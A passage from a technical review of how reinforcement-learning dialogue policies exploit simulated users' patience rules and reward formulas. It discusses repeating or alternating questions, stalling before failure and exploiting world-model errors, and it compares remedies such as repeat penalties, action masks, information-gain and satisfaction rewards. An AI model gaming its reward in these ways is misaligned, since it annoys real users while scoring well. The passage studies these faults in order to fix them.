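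Including difficult users in training helped. A small model fine-tuned only on successful conversations with cooperative users succeeded 85.1% of the time with impatient ones. When the training data also included four kinds of difficult user in equal proportions, that rose to 89.6%, and success with cooperative users rose from 91.6% to 93.5%. Because the model was trained by imitation, it could not discover by trial and error what an angry user would put up with, so the experiment does not show how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would exploit these rules.

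Some simulators from 2026 limit how long the user cooperates. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the user wants a picture, and an assistant asks questions before describing it to an image generator. An impatient version of this user answers a randomly drawn number of questions, then asks for the result. Larger numbers are more likely to be drawn, and the user answers about two thirds of the questions on average if the assistant asks as many as it is allowed.

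*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) uses a patience budget that starts at 10 points, scaled up or down for the user's persona. A question uses 2 points, a rejected proposal 4 and an unreadable message 1. When the budget runs out, the agent has to submit the answer it has. A standard user therefore has patience for five questions, or for one question and two rejected proposals. The larger deduction for rejections discourages pressing, but it is the same whether the proposal is new or one the user has already turned down.

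*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) specifies patience the most loosely. Its instructions for a basic simulated user tell the language model to end the conversation when its goal is met, when "frustration peaks", or when it has nothing left to ask. This user can leave abruptly, but the instructions don't set how many repeated questions it will tolerate. Two models following them could have very different patience, so a designer would have to measure it by repeatedly sending the user the same question.

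### Choosing a patience rule

To prevent the alternating trick, the simulator needs to count repeats by meaning instead of comparing each act only with the one before it. It can store how often the system has asked about each slot since the user answered, and keep a list of refused offers. Asking about an answered slot or repeating a refused offer then lowers the user's patience, even if other acts come in between. An offer on better terms counts as new.

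The simulated user should probably lose some patience even when the system has a good reason to ask again, because a caller often can't tell what the reason is. The patience rule should therefore include justified repeats, which the repeat share used in testing leaves out.

A simulated user can have a fixed limit on repeats or a hang-up probability that rises with each repeat. A fixed limit teaches the policy to repeat right up to it. Drawing a separate limit for each user, as PyDial can, is an easy way to get a rising probability. As in the earlier calculations, the policy's state must include a count of repeats.

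Whether patience recovers makes a large difference in noisy conditions. Suppose the recogniser catches nothing 30% of the time, with independent errors, and the system asks again each time. PyDial's default counter would then end 2.9% of conversations that need three answers and 42% of those that need ten. If every new question restored patience in full, the figures would be 0.7% and 2.4%. But full recovery also lets a policy ask five times, change the subject once and start again. One compromise would restore one point whenever the user supplies something new. The share of conversations ended would then fall between those two sets of figures, and pointless questions would restore no patience.

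The numbers should ideally come from records of people who were free to leave, analysed by how many repeats each person had heard. If the records show only which conversations succeeded, the method of Li and colleagues can be used instead. It estimates how much patience a user starts with for each goal and how much each turn uses, choosing values that leave successful users with some patience at the end and make unsuccessful ones run out on the last turn. In simulation it recovered the relative amounts well, estimating 1.04, 2.96 and 4.62 for turns that actually used 1, 3 and 5. The scale depends on an assumed minimum per turn, and halving that minimum halved the estimates.

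The method assumes that every failed conversation ended because the user lost patience, which is doubtful for real people. Li and colleagues also applied it to conversations between paid workers and dialogue systems, using 1,200 of them for training. The estimated patience left at the end was higher when workers rated the system's responses as more appropriate. But some successful conversations ended with no estimated patience left. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because people who are paid to finish a task don't behave as the method assumes.

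A simulated user with too little patience can do as much damage as one with too much, because the policy may learn to skip questions it needs to ask. Suppose a system can guess the user's price range correctly 90% of the time, and a wrong guess means failure. Under PyDial's reward, guessing and making an offer earns an average of 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 points. If the user leaves with probability h when asked, asking first earns an average of 19(1 − h) − 1, which is better only if h is below 5.3%. If 2% of real users would leave but the simulated user leaves 10% of the time, the policy learns to guess, and its success rate with people falls from 98% to 90%.

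Penalizing only repeated questions doesn't discourage the first question, but it can still discourage a useful check after a mishearing. In the earlier example of a slot with two possible values, the better plan for asking again gained only 0.26 points. A hang-up probability of just over 1% per repeated question would cancel that gain.

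## Changing the reward, the permitted actions or the training partner

A designer cannot always rewrite the simulated user. Comparing a policy with published results may require the published simulator, and good figures for people's patience are hard to find. The designer can instead keep the scripted user and change the policy's reward or permitted actions, or train the policy with a different partner.

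### Penalising turns or repeats

Take the restaurant conversation in which the system asks for the area three times. A designer could raise PyDial's penalty from one point per turn to five, or keep one point per turn and subtract another five for each repeated act. The calculated scores are:

| Conversation | 1 point per turn | 5 points per turn | 1 point per turn and 5 per repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
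| Three useful questions and an offer | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| The same, with the area question repeated twice | 14 | −10 | 4 |
| The same, with both repeats reworded | 14 | −10 | 14 |

With a penalty of five points per turn, even the conversation with no wasted turns scores 0. Penalising repeats instead leaves that conversation's score at 16, but this works only if the program can detect a repeat. A program that compares sentences would treat "Which area?" and "Where in town?" as different questions. Comparing coded acts can also miss repeats, because confirm(area=centre) and request(area) are different acts.

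The program could instead deduct points for any act that asks about a slot the user has already answered. That closes the gap but also penalises useful checks. In the earlier example of a slot with two possible values, a deduction of only 0.2 points per repeat would outweigh the benefit of asking again, so the rule needs an exception for answers recognised with low confidence.

Shimoyama and colleagues saw fewer loops in their experiment with a 30,000-point penalty for repeating the same pair of state and action. The penalty never applies if the state includes the number of turns, as in the policy that Gao and colleagues describe, because no pair then occurs twice.

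Another option is to end the conversation, as *WeaSuL*, a method for training open-ended chat agents, does under its 80% matching rule. It also ends the conversation when the agent gives a dull reply such as "I don't know". The paper does not test the effect of either rule. An agent can avoid the matching rule by rewording, and other parts of the method make this easier. The method generates candidate replies with a paraphrasing technique, and the published formula for one of its quality measures favours an utterance that resembles the agent's previous one, so a close paraphrase would score well.

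In a booking task, stopping the conversation would also need a penalty, for the same reason as a hang-up does.

Language-model agents write their own sentences, so rewording is even easier for them. Neither the training reward described earlier for LUSTER (2025) nor the one for Liu and colleagues' buyer agent (2026) penalizes repeats directly.

### Blocking acts

A mask is a rule that stops the policy from choosing certain acts in certain states. If it blocks request(area) once the user has given the area, the policy cannot ask for the area again, so the loop in the restaurant example cannot happen.

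The PyDial benchmark includes tasks with and without a mask on unreasonable acts. Geishauser and colleagues compiled results showing that the mask can make a large difference early in training. After 400 training dialogues on the laptop-shopping task without recognition errors, a competing algorithm called STRAC-S succeeded 98.5% of the time with the mask and 56.9% without it. After 4,000 dialogues, the rates were 97.6% with the mask and 92.6% without it.

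The mask may also have blocked something useful. After 4,000 dialogues on the same task, the policy of Geishauser and colleagues succeeded about as often without the mask (98.5%) as with it (97.6%), but earned more points (13.3 against 12.0). These figures imply about 6.4 turns per conversation without the mask and 7.5 with it. The paper does not explain the difference or count repeated questions.

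A mask on known slots fails when the recogniser gets a value wrong. Suppose the user says "the centre" and the recogniser returns "the south". The program marks the area as known, so the policy cannot ask for it again and offers a restaurant in the wrong part of town. If the user refuses without saying why, the policy has no direct way to find out. A safer mask would block the question only when the system is nearly certain of the value, and allow it again after the user rejects the value or an offer based on it.

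The mask does not prevent all repetition. The 2005 Communicator policies could not request a known slot but could still confirm one repeatedly. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) includes a conversation in which an agent asks a person three times which cinema they would like. The person wants to know which cinemas are showing the film, so they answer the first two requests with a question and then leave. The mask would allow all three requests because the slot is still unknown each time.

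A policy trained with a mask also never learns what the blocked acts are worth. If the designer later removes the mask, the policy may start repeating itself in deployment.

### Rewarding new information

Geishauser and colleagues reward a question for changing what the system believes about the user's wishes. Their system keeps a probability for each possible value of a slot. The information gain is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before the question and those after the answer, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The reward is +1 if the gain is at least 0.2 and −1 otherwise.

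In the paper's example, the system has no information about the price range and asks the user for it. After the answer, it assigns a 50% probability to "cheap" and divides the rest between "moderate" and "expensive", a gain of 1. A confirmation raises the probability of "cheap" to 95%, a gain of 0.22. Another question that left the probability at 95% would gain nothing, so the system would lose a point.

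This reward trains only the part of the policy that chooses which question to ask. Another part decides whether to ask a question at all, and it still learns from the ordinary reward, which is based on success and the number of turns. If the ordinary reward makes more questions worthwhile, the first part has to choose one, even if every available question would lose a point. Repeated offers also remain subject only to the ordinary reward.

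Recognition errors create two more problems, which follow from the formula:

- **A useful check can lose a point.** With two possible values and a 30% error rate, a second matching answer raises the system's confidence from 70% to about 84%. The gain is only 0.02, so the check earns the same −1 as a pointless question.
- **A mistake can earn a point.** If a mishearing moves the system's belief from "cheap" to "expensive", the probabilities change a great deal, and the reward does not depend on whether the new belief is right.

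In the human trial described earlier, the policy with this reward succeeded far more often than the one without it, but both had trained on only 200 dialogues. In simulation, the difference narrowed somewhat after 4,000 dialogues, though the policy without the reward did not overtake the other at any error rate tested. The trial is good evidence that the reward speeds up learning, but it does not show how much repetition the reward removes from a fully trained policy.

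### Rewarding satisfaction

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, replaced task success in the reward with an estimate of Interaction Quality, the five-point rating by outside listeners introduced earlier. For a conversation of T turns with a final rating q, the reward is

R = 5(q − 1) − T

A one-point drop in the rating therefore lowers the policy's reward by five points. The estimator was trained on 200 calls to a bus information line, in which three experts had rated every exchange. Two of its 16 inputs concern repetition: whether the system repeats its question from the previous turn, and how often this has happened in the last three exchanges.

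With PyDial's agenda-based user, the satisfaction reward often shortened conversations, but the success rate sometimes fell too. When the recogniser made errors 15% of the time, conversations about laptops shortened from 9.0 turns to 6.7, with no significant change in success. At the same error rate, conversations in the Cambridge hotel task shortened from 7.3 turns to 6.5, but success fell from 79% to 66%.

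Ultes and colleagues also trained policies with people recruited online. Policies trained on the satisfaction reward had the same success rate as those trained on the task-success reward, and satisfaction was slightly higher. The researchers report that the system also repeated itself less, and suggest that the repeated-question input may be responsible, but they give no count of the repetitions.

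A policy could get around this reward by alternating two questions, because neither would match the one before it. PyDial's patience counter has the same gap. The reward also uses only the rating at the end, when early repeats have dropped out of the three-exchange window. In one printed conversation with a policy trained on this reward, the system asks whether the user wants an international restaurant, asks about price, and then asks about an international restaurant again. The repetition input would not register the repeated question, though the question may have been reasonable because the user had first answered "international" instead of "yes".

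The estimator also has no information about the user's goal, so a smooth conversation that fails can score well. A failed five-turn conversation rated 4 gets 10 points, while a successful one of the same length rated 2 gets 0.

Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, tested an estimator that learns from the sequence of exchanges instead of hand-made counts. It identified 54% of ratings correctly on conversations it had not trained on, averaged over the five rating classes, against 44% for the earlier kind of estimator. The earlier kind had scored 55% in previous tests, but those tests used parts of the same conversation for both training and testing. Across five simulated tasks with a 30% error rate, a reward based on the new estimator shortened conversations from 8.2 turns to 7.7, with similar success (82%, against 83% for the task-success reward). Rojas-Barahona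 (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, reports a large improvement in task success from another satisfaction estimator. None of these figures measures repetition directly.

### Fitting the reward to people's ratings

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, derived a reward from questionnaires. They had 21 people use an in-car music player while a hidden person played the part of the system. A regression then predicted how easy people found the task:

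Task ease = −20.2 × length + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

The presentation score comes from questions about how the system showed and read out its results. The three inputs have different units, so the weights are not directly comparable. The regression accounted for only 14% of the variation in people's ratings, so it may miss much of their annoyance.

Rieser and Lemon trained a policy on this reward and tested it with 17 people in 204 conversations. People rated task ease at 5.51 with this policy, compared with 4.78 with a policy that imitated the hidden operators, and conversations averaged 5.1 turns instead of 5.9. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two policies also learned in different ways.

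The formula penalises length but not repetition, so a repeated question is penalised as much as a useful one. During training, the program also penalised slots that the system had filled but not confirmed, because 30% of them could be wrong. In the human test, people typed their answers, which removed speech recognition errors. Rieser and Lemon acknowledge that the policy still confirmed more often than necessary. The penalty made sense in the noisy simulation but led to these needless questions in the trial.

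### Training on people

Gašić and colleagues showed in 2011 that a policy could learn directly from live users, whose patience does not have to be scripted. But the policy can learn from their annoyance only if that annoyance affects the reward or the course of the conversation. Ultes and colleagues print a conversation between a user and a policy trained on 387 conversations with people, with task success as the reward. The user asks for an expensive European restaurant. The system later asks for the price range three times in a row, although the user says "expensive" again after the second request. Recognition errors may explain this, but the user stayed and the conversation still counted as a success.

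Ultes and colleagues found users' yes-or-no answers about success unreliable, so for the task-success reward they used only conversations in which the answer matched an objective check. Gao and colleagues describe a method by Su and colleagues (2016) that learns the reward and the policy together from live users. It uses active learning, which means users are asked for a label only when the label is predicted to be informative. This reduces the number of questions at the end of conversations, but a label that records only success still doesn't measure annoyance.

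*Deep Dyna-Q* reduces the number of real conversations needed to train a policy. After each real conversation, the program updates the policy and a "world model", a neural network that imitates the user. The policy then trains on K conversations with the world model before the next real one. For each system act, the world model predicts the user's reply, the reward and whether the conversation ends, so it can in principle learn when people leave.

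In the experiment with people, participants booking cinema tickets could abandon the conversation at any time, and abandoned conversations counted as failures. Each training epoch added one real conversation.

| Training | Success at epoch 100 | Success at epoch 200 | Turns at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations only | 0% | 45.5% | 30.4 |
| With 5 simulated conversations per real one | 46.2% | 60.0% | 26.3 |
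| With 10 simulated conversations per real one | 55.6% | 73.3% | 20.2 |

At epoch 100, the agent in the first row produced the conversation with three requests for the cinema. Peng and colleagues attribute its behaviour to too little training, which fits its success rate of zero.

However, their reward could also have encouraged stalling. It gives 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn, and the discount factor is 0.95. By the earlier formula, ten pointless turns before a certain failure raise the discounted return from −40 to about −32. A discount factor above 0.975 would remove that incentive, but more practice would not.

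A policy can exploit errors in the world model, as it can with any other simulated user. Peng and colleagues tested the method with a scripted user in place of people. Success at epoch 300 was 78.4% when the world model kept learning and 64.1% when they froze it after initial training. They also reduced simulated practice late in training because poor simulated conversations were likely to harm an already good policy. The world model could predict that a user would leave after a third request only if its input distinguished that request from the first.

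### Training both sides

If the simulated user also learns, a policy can no longer rely on the user giving in by a fixed rule. Take the bicycle seller whose scripted buyer raises the bid by £10 after every refusal. A buyer that learns to save money might hold at £60, because raising its bid only makes the bicycle more expensive. The seller would then score 9 points by accepting at once and lose a point with each refusal, so pressing would only lower its score.

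This depends on the user having its own reward. If both sides earn 20 points for a booking and lose one per turn, the user has no reason to leave an annoying system while a booking is still possible, because leaving gives up the 20 points. Joint training would shorten the conversation but would not teach the user impatience. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, the trained user repeated itself less, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a system that repeats itself.

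The two sides can also adapt to each other in ways that do not carry over to people. A simulated user might learn that a second request(area) is a request for the price. Testing the policy with simulated users from other training runs would expose such a convention.

### The remedies compared

Most entries in this table follow from how the remedies work, because few of the studies counted repeated acts.

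| Remedy | Fault removed | Fault left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger turn penalty | Repeats that gain less than the penalty | Repeats that gain more | Useful questions lose as much as repeats |
| Charge for repeated acts | Repeats that the program recognises | The same request in another form | An exception for doubtful answers |
| Ending the conversation after a repeat | Nearly identical consecutive utterances | Rewording and alternation | A separate penalty, if ending early is otherwise free |
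| Blocking requests for known slots | Requests the user has already answered | Repeated confirmations and offers, and requests the user cannot answer | Errors the system cannot correct, unless the mask allows for doubt |
| Information-gain reward | Questions that change nothing | Repeated offers, and questions that gain from recognition errors | A system that tracks probabilities, and fewer useful checks |
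| Satisfaction reward | Immediate repeats, according to Ultes and colleagues | Alternation, early repeats and smooth failures | Expert ratings of every exchange, and sometimes lower success |
| Reward fitted to questionnaires | Unnecessary length | Repeats that the formula treats like useful turns | A study with people, for a prediction that may be weak |
| Training on people | Habits that make people leave or that lower the reward | Repeats that people tolerate | Hundreds of real conversations |
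| *Deep Dyna-Q* | The same, with fewer real conversations | Habits that exploit the world model | Real conversations and a model that needs updating |
| Training both sides | Reliance on a fixed rule for giving in | Conventions that people do not share | A separate reward for the user, and tests with other partners |
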